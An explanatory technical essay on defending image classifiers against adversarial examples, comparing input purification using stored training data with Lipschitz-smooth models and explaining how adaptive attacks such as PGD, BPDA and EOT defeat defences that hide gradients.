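# Purifying inputs with training data versus making the model smooth: two defences against adversarial examples

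## Adversarial examples and the two kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), reprints the standard illustration. An image classifier labels a photograph a panda. After an attacker adds faint noise, the classifier labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although a person still sees a panda. The problem is older than deep learning. Researchers were fooling linear spam filters this way in 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to produce such inputs using a model's gradients.

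Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision after more than a decade of work. Among the many defences researchers have tried, two families rest on nearly opposite ideas. One repairs the input before the model classifies it, by pulling it toward examples of normal data. The other leaves the input alone and builds a model whose output cannot change much when any input changes slightly.

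### The attack as an optimisation problem

Take a classifier f that gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. A loss function, loss(f(x), y), is large when f gives the true label y of the input x a low score. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the loss small. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

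Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. Without a budget the problem is trivial, since the attacker could replace the panda image with a photo of a gibbon, and the changed label would be correct.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size, and two norms are most common in the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the summed squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each by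 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so a robustness figure means little unless its norm and ε are given.

Real attackers don't have to respect either norm. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that these budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow, well-defined threat will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

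The standard method for solving the attacker's problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's reference attack. For an ℓ∞ budget each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(xₜ), y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves by the same small step α. The projection Π then clips each pixel to within ε of its original value to keep the change within the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker instead steps along the gradient itself and shortens δ whenever its length exceeds the budget. The attacker repeats the step many times, often from several random starting points.

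PGD can miss the worst perturbation because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. However, they tested ordinary networks with usable gradients, and a defence that inserts a random or non-differentiable step in front of the network makes the gradients unusable.

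### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. A black-box attacker knows none of these, and must either query the model or build an attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers. Still, NIST reports that recent query attacks often succeed with fewer than a thousand queries.

Grey-box covers a wide range of settings between white-box and black-box. The attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or the model but not its training data. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) tested a defence that finds a test image's nearest matches in a huge database and classifies those instead of the image itself. In the main grey-box experiments, the attacker has the defender's network but attacks it without taking the database into account.

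Such partial knowledge is a poor standard for judging a defence, although Dubey and colleagues argue that it is the usual case in practice and are probably right about most attackers. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that one should assume the adversary knows how the system works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets these conditions. A database of billions of images is a poor secret because its owner could hardly replace it after a leak. White-box robustness also carries over to weaker attackers, whereas black-box robustness is no evidence of robustness to stronger ones.

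There is also a statistical reason. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker searches for such inputs deliberately.

A standard attack may not test a defence fairly, even if the attacker knows the model's weights. Many defences spoil the gradients that PGD needs without removing the adversarial examples, so the attack stalls and the defence looks strong. This effect is called gradient masking. A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using whatever is known about it. Adaptive attacks typically use BPDA, which substitutes a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient of a step that is hard to differentiate, and EOT, which averages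 gradients over many runs of a random step. Defences have often failed this kind of test. NIST cites one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented thirteen published defences.

### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

For each test image, we want to know whether any perturbation within the budget makes the prediction wrong. Nobody can try them all, and computing the exact answer for a neural network is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), which means every known algorithm can take impractically long in the worst case. Researchers therefore approximate the answer from two sides.

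Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because a stronger attack may exist that nobody has found. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which someone has proved that the model answers correctly under every perturbation within a stated radius. It is a lower bound, because a model may resist perturbations in cases where the proof technique is too crude to show it. Provided that all three refer to the same norm and budget,

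certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst attack ≤ robust accuracy

The upper figure moves as attacks improve. Mądry and colleagues reported above 89% for their network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against the strongest attacks they had in 2017. By 2019 a newer attack had brought it to 88%. That is an unusually small correction. A certified figure cannot fall in this way unless the proof or its implementation contains a mistake, since it already covers attacks that nobody has invented. (Some certificates are statistical and hold only with high probability.)

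The gap between the two figures can be wide, and a low certified figure alone does not show that a model is weak. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) pairs certified accuracy with clean accuracy, the score on unaltered images. The pairing matters because a useless model can be perfectly stable. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 at any radius.

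### Purifiers and the data manifold

A purifier is a function g that alters the input before classification, so that the system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). *DBLP* (2025), which describes a recent purifier, states the aim as turning an adversarial input into something close to the clean original, so that f classifies it correctly. Some purifiers apply the same idea to the network's internal features. To determine what clean data look like, g may search a reference set of stored examples or use a generative model trained on normal images. *PurSAMERE* (2026) distinguishes methods that project an input onto a learned surface from methods that push it toward regions where data are dense.

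Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays. Researchers usually assume that these images lie on or near a thin surface in that space, called the data manifold. Purification defences all rely on the premise that an attack pushes an image off this surface, so moving the image back should undo the attack.

There is fairly good evidence for the premise that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, by taking the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them at random. They attacked a classifier on these images and projected each adversarial image onto the manifold. The projection almost always landed on the original test image, so the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles.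 However, the projection held the letter and font fixed at their true values, which a defender does not know, so the experiment leaves open whether purification would work without that information.

*GeoDetect* (2026) extends the finding to CLIP, a larger model that represents images and text in one shared space. It found that attacks shift an image's representation into directions that clean images rarely use. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric reason why leaving the manifold is so easy. They estimate that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 dimensions, whereas the inputs that a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. Such a set nearly fills the space, so almost any image is close to inputs that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class. Their evidence that this causes adversarial examples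 is limited to a toy model and a correlation across 18 networks, so it is still only a plausible hypothesis.

Even if ordinary adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, purification would not stop every attack. Stutz and colleagues also searched along the manifold, using a generative model for each class, and found adversarial examples there, such as an 8 without its tail. These were much harder to find than ordinary ones, but a perfect purifier would leave them unchanged because they are already on the manifold.

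The other difficulty, the premise's scope, seems to me more serious for a defender. The experiments above attacked classifiers that had no purifier. Once g is in place, an informed attacker maximises loss(f(g(x + δ)), y). Attacks on f leave the manifold at right angles, but this is weak evidence about which perturbations survive g.

### Smooth models

The second family makes no assumption about where attacks go. It bounds how fast the output of f can change:

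‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of f. The bound is a form of global smoothness because it applies to every input, from photographs to noise, whether or not the training data contained anything similar. If the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the runner-up, is large enough relative to L, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction, which is therefore certified. Networks built this way have the practical advantage that a single pass yields the certificate, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Randomised smoothing reaches a similar end by classifying many noisy copies of the input and taking the most frequent answer.

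A small Lipschitz constant L is useful only if the classifier also has wide margins on the correct classes. A classifier that always outputs "cat", for example, has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Training has to produce the wide margins, and Lai and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz constraint makes this hard by limiting how complex a function the network can represent.

### Adversarial training, which is neither

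The most familiar defence belongs to neither family. Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns. For each batch of training images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, with their correct labels. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the aim is to find weights θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

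The inner maximum is the same problem the attacker solves. Reducing it makes the loss low and fairly flat throughout a small ball around x. In practice, the average is taken over the training set, so the objective does not constrain the model outside the balls around the training points. Even inside them, PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, and Melis and colleagues observe that the resulting networks are generally hard to certify.

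In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a network's internal features to measure the distance from each test image to its five nearest training images. They found that attacks on adversarially trained models succeeded more often as that distance grew. They then reduced the contrast of MNIST digits by 30%. An adversarially trained model still classified 98.4% of the altered digits correctly, but the attack's success rate at ε = 0.3 rose from 9.7% to 98.6%.

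Part of that jump is an artefact, because the same ε is a larger change relative to a fainter digit. When ε was reduced in proportion, to 0.21, the rate was still 82.45%. Reducing the contrast by only 10% gave a rate of 75.2% at the full ε, but 15.2% at the proportionally reduced one. Zhang and colleagues also found that, by their own measure, the faded digits were barely farther from the training set than the originals, which suggests that distance alone doesn't explain the result. The experiment does show that robustness around the training images need not extend to other images that the model classifies correctly.

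An adversarially trained network lacks the global bound of a smooth model. It is also not a purifier, because it classifies the input unchanged and uses no examples at test time. It is the usual baseline for both defences.

The choice between purification and smoothness depends on how much each defence relies on the training set and how well it withstands adaptive attacks. A purifier needs stored or learned examples near whatever input it receives. A Lipschitz bound holds without any data, but the margins that make it useful depend on data. A purifier also gives an adaptive attacker another component to exploit, whereas a valid certificate covers every attack within its radius, though that radius may be small.

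## Denoising an input with stored training examples

A defender who stores training images can clean a test image by moving it toward the stored images it resembles. The mathematics comes from graph signal denoising, which cleans noisy measurements when some of them should agree. For example, if ten thermometers are in one room and one reads five degrees above the rest, it makes sense to adjust that reading toward the others.

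### Denoising on a graph

A graph consists of nodes and weighted edges between them. Lassance, Bontonou and colleagues (2021), in *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods*, review methods in which each node is a data sample, such as an image, and the edge between two nodes reflects how similar their features are inside a neural network. Let A be the matrix of edge weights and D the diagonal matrix that holds each node's total edge weight. The matrix L = D − A is the graph Laplacian. If X has one row of noisy features per node, graph signal denoising looks for cleaned features F that

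minimise ‖F − X‖² + λ · tr(FᵀLF)

The first term keeps F close to what was observed. The second is shorthand for a sum over the edges:

tr(FᵀLF) = sum over edges (i, j) of Aᵢⱼ · ‖Fᵢ − Fⱼ‖²

This sum is large when strongly connected nodes have different features. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. At λ = 0 the features stay as they are, and as λ grows, the features within each connected group of nodes move toward a common value.

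Denoising helps a classifier only if neighbours usually belong to the same class. In an example from Lassance and colleagues, the only feature is 1 for images of one class, say cats, and 0 for all others. The penalty is then the total weight of the edges between cat images and other images.

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives 2(F − X) + 2λLF = 0, and therefore

F = (I + λL)⁻¹X

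Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, which is impractical for large graphs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution*, describe the usual way round this. They link each node to itself and rescale the edge weights, so that L = I − Ã, where Ã is the matrix of rescaled weights. The inverse then becomes a series:

F = 1/(1+λ) · [ X + (λ/(1+λ)) · ÃX + (λ/(1+λ))² · Ã²X + … ]

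Multiplying by Ã is a graph convolution, which replaces each node's features with a weighted average over the node and its neighbours. Multiplying by Ã² extends the average to the neighbours' neighbours. With λ = 1, successive terms have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the first four make up 15/16 of the total. A few convolutions therefore come close to the exact solution.

One graph convolution is one gradient descent step toward the denoised features. At the starting point F = X, the first term of the objective has zero gradient, so a step of size 1/(2λ) gives X − LX, which equals ÃX.

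The exact solution also acts as a filter. Each eigenvector of L is a pattern of variation over the graph, and its eigenvalue μ measures how sharply the pattern changes between neighbours. Denoising multiplies each pattern by 1/(1 + λμ). With L rescaled, μ lies between 0 and 2, so at λ = 1 a pattern with μ = 0 is unchanged, while one with μ = 2 would shrink to a third of its size.

### When an attacker controls one node

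Averaging works well against independent noise because errors at different nodes tend to cancel. If the noise at each node has variance v, an equal average over m nodes has variance v/m, so averaging over 25 neighbours cuts the typical error to a fifth. Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the whole series. Less noise remains when each average draws evenly on many nodes, while a node that takes nearly all its weight from one neighbour gains little.

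An attack at test time looks quite different. The stored images are clean, only the test image has changed, and the change is deliberate. Suppose that the stored features x₁, …, xₘ stay fixed and that the edges to the test features x have weights wⱼ that sum to one. The denoising objective then has the solution

g(x) = (x + λ · Σ wⱼxⱼ) / (1 + λ)

The weights wⱼ depend on x, because the defence looks for neighbours of the image that the attacker has altered. An attacker who cannot corrupt the stored images can therefore still influence which of them enter the average, Σ wⱼxⱼ. If the weights were constant, this would be an excellent defence, since λ = 9 would leave only a tenth of the attacker's change. Because they are not, x still affects the output even when λ is so large that only the average of the neighbours remains.

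Liu and colleagues deal with a related danger in graphs whose edges come with the data, such as links between documents. An attacker may add false edges to such a graph, and averaging then mixes in features from unrelated nodes. Their defence recomputes each edge's weight from the similarity of the features at its two ends, which gives little weight to false edges between unlike nodes. This works because the attacker has changed the edges but not the features. An image defence computes its edges from the features, which the attacker does control, so it has no independent evidence to check them against.

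A one-dimensional example shows what an average of this kind does to an attack. Take two training points, −1 and +1, and give each a Gaussian weight exp(−(x − xⱼ)²/2σ²), divided by the sum of both weights. Most of each exponent cancels, which leaves

g(x) = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²)

For σ² = 0.25, the slope of this function is about 0.005 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 0. An attacker who moves an input from 1 to 0.5 changes the purified value only from 0.999 to 0.964, but moving an input from 0.1 to −0.1 changes it from 0.38 to −0.38, almost four times the original change. The purifier shrinks small changes to inputs more than about 0.33 from zero and enlarges small changes to inputs closer to zero.

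The same holds in higher dimensions. With Gaussian weights, the matrix of slopes of g is the weighted covariance of the stored points divided by σ². The purifier is therefore steeper where the heavily weighted points differ more from one another, as they often do between classes.

The flat regions are useful if the classifier behind the purifier has a badly placed boundary. If a classifier outputs "positive" only above 0.9, an attacker can get the training point at +1 misclassified by moving it just over 0.1. With the purifier in front, the attacker has to push tanh(4x) below 0.9, which requires moving x below 0.37, a change of 0.63. But a classifier with its boundary at 0 is no more robust with the purifier, because tanh(4x) always has the same sign as x. The purifier can compensate for a boundary that is too close to the training data, but it cannot move the two classes farther apart.

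A function that sends −1 to −1 and +1 to +1 cannot be flat everywhere. Its average slope between those points is 1, so if it is nearly flat at both ends, it must be steep somewhere in the middle. A larger σ² reduces the slope in the middle. At σ² = 1 the steepest slope is 1, but the purifier then moves the training points to about ±0.76, and the slope at those points rises to 0.42. A Lipschitz network instead limits the steepest slope and is less flat near the training data as a result.

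### Averaging features inside the network

Svoboda, Masci and colleagues (2018), in *PeerNets*, insert graph convolutions between the ordinary layers of an image classifier. At any layer, the network represents an image as a grid of positions, which they call pixels, each with its own list of features. Their added layer treats every pixel of the test image separately:

1. It compares the pixel's features with those of every pixel in a set of training images, the "peers", and selects the ten nearest, using a measure such as the angle between the two lists of features.
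2. A small trained layer scores each of the ten matches, and dividing by the sum of the scores turns them into attention weights that add up to one.
3. The weighted average of the ten matches replaces the pixel's own features.

Different parts of one image can therefore draw on different training images. Searching every pixel of the whole training set would take too much memory and time, so the defence uses a small random set of training images as peers, 50 in the main CIFAR-10 tests. It classifies the image several times with different random sets and averages the results. During training, the other images in the batch serve as peers, and randomly dropping some distances and attention weights compensates for the small batches.

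The main test used a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Svoboda and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each network and limited its ℓ2 length to ρ times the average length of a training image. On CIFAR-10, they compared ResNet-32, a standard 32-layer classifier, with a version that contains two peer layers. They also tested a version of each network with twice as many features in its later layers.

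| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ρ = 0.04 | ρ = 0.08 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 92.73% | 55.27% | 26.84% | 22.74% |
| ResNet-32 with peer layers | 89.30% | 87.27% | 83.32% | 70.01% |
| Wider ResNet-32 | 94.17% | 44.51% | 16.65% | 12.58% |
| Wider ResNet-32 with peer layers | 90.72% | 85.26% | 75.46% | 60.75% |

At ρ = 0.10, the peer layers more than triple the accuracy, but they lower accuracy on clean images by 3.4 percentage points. Averaging over random peer sets adds little, since a single set gives 69.33% and ten give 70.01%. Widening the network lowers accuracy at ρ = 0.10 by 9.3 points with the defence and 10.2 points without it. These figures hardly support Svoboda and colleagues' argument that widening the defended network recovers some clean accuracy without the large loss of robustness that it causes in an ordinary network.

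A universal perturbation is also a favourable test for this defence, because the attacker uses one pattern for all images and so cannot steer a particular image toward particular neighbours. The defence helped less against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes a perturbation for each image in a single full-sized gradient step. At ε = 0.1, FGSM changed the prediction on 89.7% of images for the ordinary network and 61.6% for the defended one. At ε = 0.01, the rates were 71.1% and 17.7%. In a test on 100 images, another simple gradient attack succeeded 59% of the time against the ordinary network and 22% against the defended one.

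Unusually, the universal patterns computed for PeerNets had their strongest noise in the background of the image rather than in the centre, where the object usually is. Svoboda and colleagues attribute this to the attack targeting the neighbour search. If they are right, even an attack that was not designed for this defence had begun to exploit the choice of neighbours.

The peer layers also slow the network down. An unoptimised version took 1.5 seconds to classify 100 images with 100 peers, compared with 0.4 seconds for the ordinary network. Averaging over more peer sets requires more passes through the network.

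Whole images can take the place of pixels. Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, use a fixed, pretrained network to compute features of the test image and retrieve the K training images with the nearest features, where K is 5 or 10. Another feature extractor, φ, then processes both the test image x and the retrieved images x₁, …, x_K. The final classifier never receives φ(x) itself. It receives only

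P(x) = Σ αₖ · φ(xₖ), with every αₖ ≥ 0 and Σ αₖ = 1

The convex hull of the retrieved features is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. For three points, it is the triangle between them. Zhao and Cho treat the hull as a local approximation to the data manifold and describe P(x) as the projection of the image onto the hull.

The term "projection" is used loosely here, because P(x) need not be the point of the hull nearest to φ(x). Finding that point would mean solving an optimisation problem for every image, so the network learns to choose the weights instead. It scores each retrieved image by φ(xₖ)ᵀUφ(x), where U is a trained matrix, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to get the weights. Training adjusts U to make the classification correct.

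The design still restricts the attacker, because the classifier's input stays inside the hull of features from real training images however the attacker changes x. If the classifier were correct at every point in such a hull, the attacker could succeed only by changing which images the search retrieves.

Ordinary training covers only a few points in each hull, so Zhao and Cho add a step called local mixup. They pick random points in the hull and mix the labels in the same proportions as the features. A point made of 70% of a cat's features and 30% of a dog's gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". This trains the classifier's predictions to change gradually across the hull.

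On CIFAR-10, a retrieval-augmented network with ten neighbours and local mixup classified 80.80% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.15% for an ordinary network. With five neighbours, accuracy fell to 75.6%. Zhao and Cho then attacked the network that supplies the retrieval features, together with its original classifier, and passed the resulting images to the full system. Iterated FGSM, a close relative of PGD, reduced accuracy to 2.59% for the ordinary network and 54.36% for the retrieval-augmented one, using perturbations with an ℓ2 length of about 0.5. Many of the retrieved images still showed the right kind of object after an attack. In one example, the images retrieved for an altered photo of a fish mostly showed other fish, though sometimes of a different species.

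The gap was even larger against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters a network's prediction. The ordinary network's accuracy was 0.34% and the retrieval-augmented network's was 71.26%. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit, because DeepFool stops as soon as it fools the network it attacks, and such a small perturbation may not fool a different system. The defended accuracy fell only from 73.63% to 71.26% when the permitted perturbation grew, as one would expect if DeepFool used little of what it was allowed.

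The method did less well on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Here Zhao and Cho counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Retrieval lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.98% to 77.68%. It raised accuracy from 1.82% to 17.67% under the strongest iterated FGSM attack in the test, but only from 15% to 20.17% under a mild single-step attack.

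Zhao and Cho also suggest that the search engine adds robustness because attackers cannot differentiate through it. Some of the apparent gain may therefore be gradient masking. They give no running times, but note that retrieving more images improves clean accuracy and requires more computation.

### Averaging labels and predictions

A defence can also leave the features unchanged and use the stored examples only in the final classification step. An ordinary classifier ends with a softmax layer, which uses fixed weights to turn an image's features into class probabilities. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense via the Data-Dependent Activation, Total Variation Minimization, and Adversarial Training*, replace this layer with a weighted nonlocal Laplacian (WNLL), which infers the labels of test images from labelled training images. Wang and Osher (2019) describe the algorithm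 at greater length in *Graph Interpolating Activation Improves Both Natural and Robust Accuracies*.

The defence sets aside some labelled training images, called the template. The network computes features for the template and for a batch of test images, and Gaussian weights link each image to its nearest neighbours. The width of the Gaussian is the distance to one of those neighbours, so it adjusts to how crowded the region is. The WNLL then assigns a label u to every image by starting from this problem:

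minimise ½ · Σ w(x, y) · (u(x) − u(y))², with u equal to the true label on the template

The weighted nonlocal Laplacian (WNLL) applies the edge penalty from graph denoising to labels instead of features. Minimising this penalty makes each test image's label a weighted average of its neighbours' labels. Those neighbours can include other test images, whose labels are also unknown, so the method finds all the unknown labels together by solving a system of linear equations. When the template is small, unlabelled neighbours would dominate the averages, so the WNLL gives template images extra weight. If the template is too large to process at once, Wang and Osher divide it into batches and take a majority vote.

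The solution of these equations has no simple gradient, which complicates training. Wang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary linear layer alongside the WNLL, train the two in alternation, and use the linear layer's gradient as a substitute. They use the same substitute when they attack the trained network.

The WNLL improved accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer network scored 94.5% with it and 93.0% with softmax. Under single-step FGSM at ε = 0.02, the WNLL raised accuracy from 36.9% to 58.5%. But ten steps of iterated FGSM with the same budget reduced accuracy to 0.49% with the WNLL and 0% with softmax, so the WNLL alone offers almost no protection against an iterated attack. The attack used to test PeerNets was weak by comparison, since it changed only 59% of an undefended network's predictions at ε = 0.1, a much larger budget.

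Wang and colleagues report a much larger improvement in their abstract, 38.9 percentage points under the strongest iterated attack. To get it, they combined the WNLL with total variation minimisation, which rebuilds each image from a random subset of its pixels and smooths away fine detail, and added smoothed images to the training set. This combination reached 39.1% at ε = 0.1, but the same combination with softmax in place of the WNLL reached 37.9%. The WNLL therefore accounts for only 1.2 points of the improvement, and the other two measures account for nearly all the rest.

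Replacing softmax with the WNLL appears to help more when combined with adversarial training. Wang and colleagues report that it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained 20-layer network under iterated FGSM from about 46% to about 69%. The comparison is uneven because the attack used the exact gradient for the softmax network but only a stand-in for the WNLL network. Part of the difference may therefore come from a weaker attack.

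The WNLL layer is the slowest of these designs relative to its baseline. Testing the 20-layer network with it on CIFAR-10 took 14.09 seconds instead of 0.657, about 21 times as long, because the layer has to find neighbours and solve the equations. Testing also needed about 55% more memory.

The web-scale search of Dubey and colleagues avoids most of this delay by classifying its database before any test image arrives. An ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, labels every image in the database, and the defender stores the predictions. In the best-performing version, the database holds a billion public images from a social media site, chosen because their hashtags match ImageNet classes.

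The defence then runs a test image through the same network up to one of the late layers and compresses the resulting features to 256 numbers. It finds the 50 database images with the nearest features, averages their stored predictions, and predicts the class with the highest average.

Some of the 50 neighbours show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class, and the classifier's predictions for them are vague. The best of the weighting schemes that Dubey and colleagues tried reduces their influence. If s₁ is a neighbour's highest class probability, s₂ the next, and so on, its weight is

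w = (s₁ − s₂)³ + (s₁ − s₃)³ + … + (s₁ − s₂₁)³

A neighbour with all its probability on one class gets a weight of 20, one split evenly between two classes gets about 2.4, and one spread evenly over all classes gets zero. Grey-box accuracy was 46.2% with this weighting, compared with 41.5% with a plain average.

The undefended classifier scored 3.8% in the same grey-box test. The attacker ignored the search and ran ten steps of PGD against the ResNet-50, with perturbations of up to 6% of the image's ℓ2 length. When the attacker used a smaller network as a substitute, accuracy was 58.7% with the search and 4.6% without it. On clean images, the defence lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 68.1%.

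Dubey and colleagues attribute the effect to the search bringing images back toward the data manifold, but a simpler explanation may be that perturbations tuned to one network often lose much of their effect after any processing the attacker ignored. They also tested a defence that uses no database and averages the classifier's predictions over random crops of the test image. It scored 45.6% in the grey-box setting, only 0.6 points below the billion-image search, so the grey-box result is weak evidence that the neighbours themselves are responsible. The search had a clearer lead in the black-box test, 58.7% to 51.2%. An attacker who takes the search into account and has the same database can defeat most of the defence.

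With features from earlier layers of the network, accuracy fell less as the perturbation grew, because a small change in the pixels had not yet become a large change in the features. But these features were worse at finding images of the same kind of object, and gave lower accuracy overall. The remaining mistakes were often mild, such as labelling a golden retriever as a labrador. Dubey and colleagues argue that counting such mistakes as successful attacks overstates the danger. An attacker who wants a banned image to pass as harmless needs a much bigger change of label.

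Each query needs one pass through the network and a search that takes milliseconds, even with billions of images. Storage and preparation are more demanding. At four bytes per number, the features of a billion images would fill about a terabyte, and their full class probabilities about four more. The defender also has to run the classifier on every image before the system can answer any queries.

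## Adaptive attacks on defences that look up training examples

Most results in the previous section were measured against attackers who ignored the stored examples or lacked an exact gradient through the search. Looking up an example usually stops a gradient attack, so high accuracy under such an attack may mean only that the defence is hard to differentiate.

### How a lookup hides the gradient

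The one-dimensional purifier with training points at −1 and +1 outputs tanh(x/σ²). As σ shrinks, this curve approaches a step that sends every negative input to −1 and every positive input to +1, just as a search for the single nearest neighbour would. An attacker can still push an input at 0.1 across the boundary at 0 by moving it slightly more than 0.1. But PGD follows the slope, which at 0.1 falls from 3.4 when σ² = 0.25 to less than one millionth when σ² = 0.01. With an exact step, the slope there is zero and PGD never moves the input.

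The web-scale search of Dubey and colleagues averages the stored predictions for an image's 50 neighbours, with weights that depend only on those predictions. Altering the image changes the output only if it changes which images are among the 50. Until then, the output is constant and the gradient is zero.

PeerNets has a gradient, because its attention weights vary smoothly with the features of the test image, but this gradient leaves out the effect of replacing one neighbour with another. The peers are also chosen at random, so an attack step that works against one set of peers may have little effect against the next.

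Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe both problems in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They call gradients "shattered" when a non-differentiable step makes them missing or wrong, and "stochastic" when they depend on randomness at test time. Very deep computations can also make gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without certifying it. Seven relied on gradients with at least one of these problems, and the new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

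A defence's gradient may be hidden if a single-step attack beats an iterated one or a black-box attack beats a white-box one, because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker. Other warning signs are a success rate that does not rise with the budget or stays below 100% when the budget is unlimited, and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

### BPDA and EOT

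BPDA deals with the non-differentiable step. Suppose the system computes f(g(x)), where f is an ordinary network and g is a purifier without a usable gradient. Each step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Run the real purifier to get z = g(x).
2. Run the classifier on z and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z by ordinary backpropagation.
3. Multiply this gradient by the derivative of a differentiable stand-in for g.
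4. Move x in the resulting direction, bring it back within the budget and repeat.

If g returns an image close to its input, the identity function can serve as the stand-in. Its derivative is 1, so the attacker uses the gradient from the second step unchanged:

∇ₓ loss(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z loss(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

BPDA uses the stand-in for g only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in place of g in the first step, the attack failed against one defence and was many times less effective against another. BPDA usually needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are slightly wrong.

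The identity function poorly approximates a search that returns other photographs, so the attacker needs a smooth approximation, such as an average over many stored images with weights that fall gradually with distance. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker could use the exact step function in the forward pass and take the gradient from tanh(4x). At x = 0.1 the slope is 3.4, from which the attacker can tell which way the boundary lies.

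EOT deals with randomness. If t is a random transformation inside the defence, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[loss(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ loss(f(t(x)), y)]

At each step the attacker draws k versions of t, computes a gradient for each and moves along their average. The average's random error shrinks as 1/√k, so k need not be large. Against a defence that switches off random neurons, ten draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. Another defence resizes and pads images at random. Its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Their strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while EOT reduced it to 0%.

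Image quilting is a lookup defence that rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images, with some randomness. It belongs to a group of five image transformations, the strongest of which kept accuracy above 60% in its inventors' tests. Athalye and colleagues bypassed all five, using BPDA and EOT together against quilting, and cut accuracy for the strongest to 0%. Quilting had scored 61.8% in the black-box comparison by Dubey and colleagues, slightly better than their billion-image search. A high black-box score is therefore a poor guide to how well a lookup defence will withstand an informed attacker.

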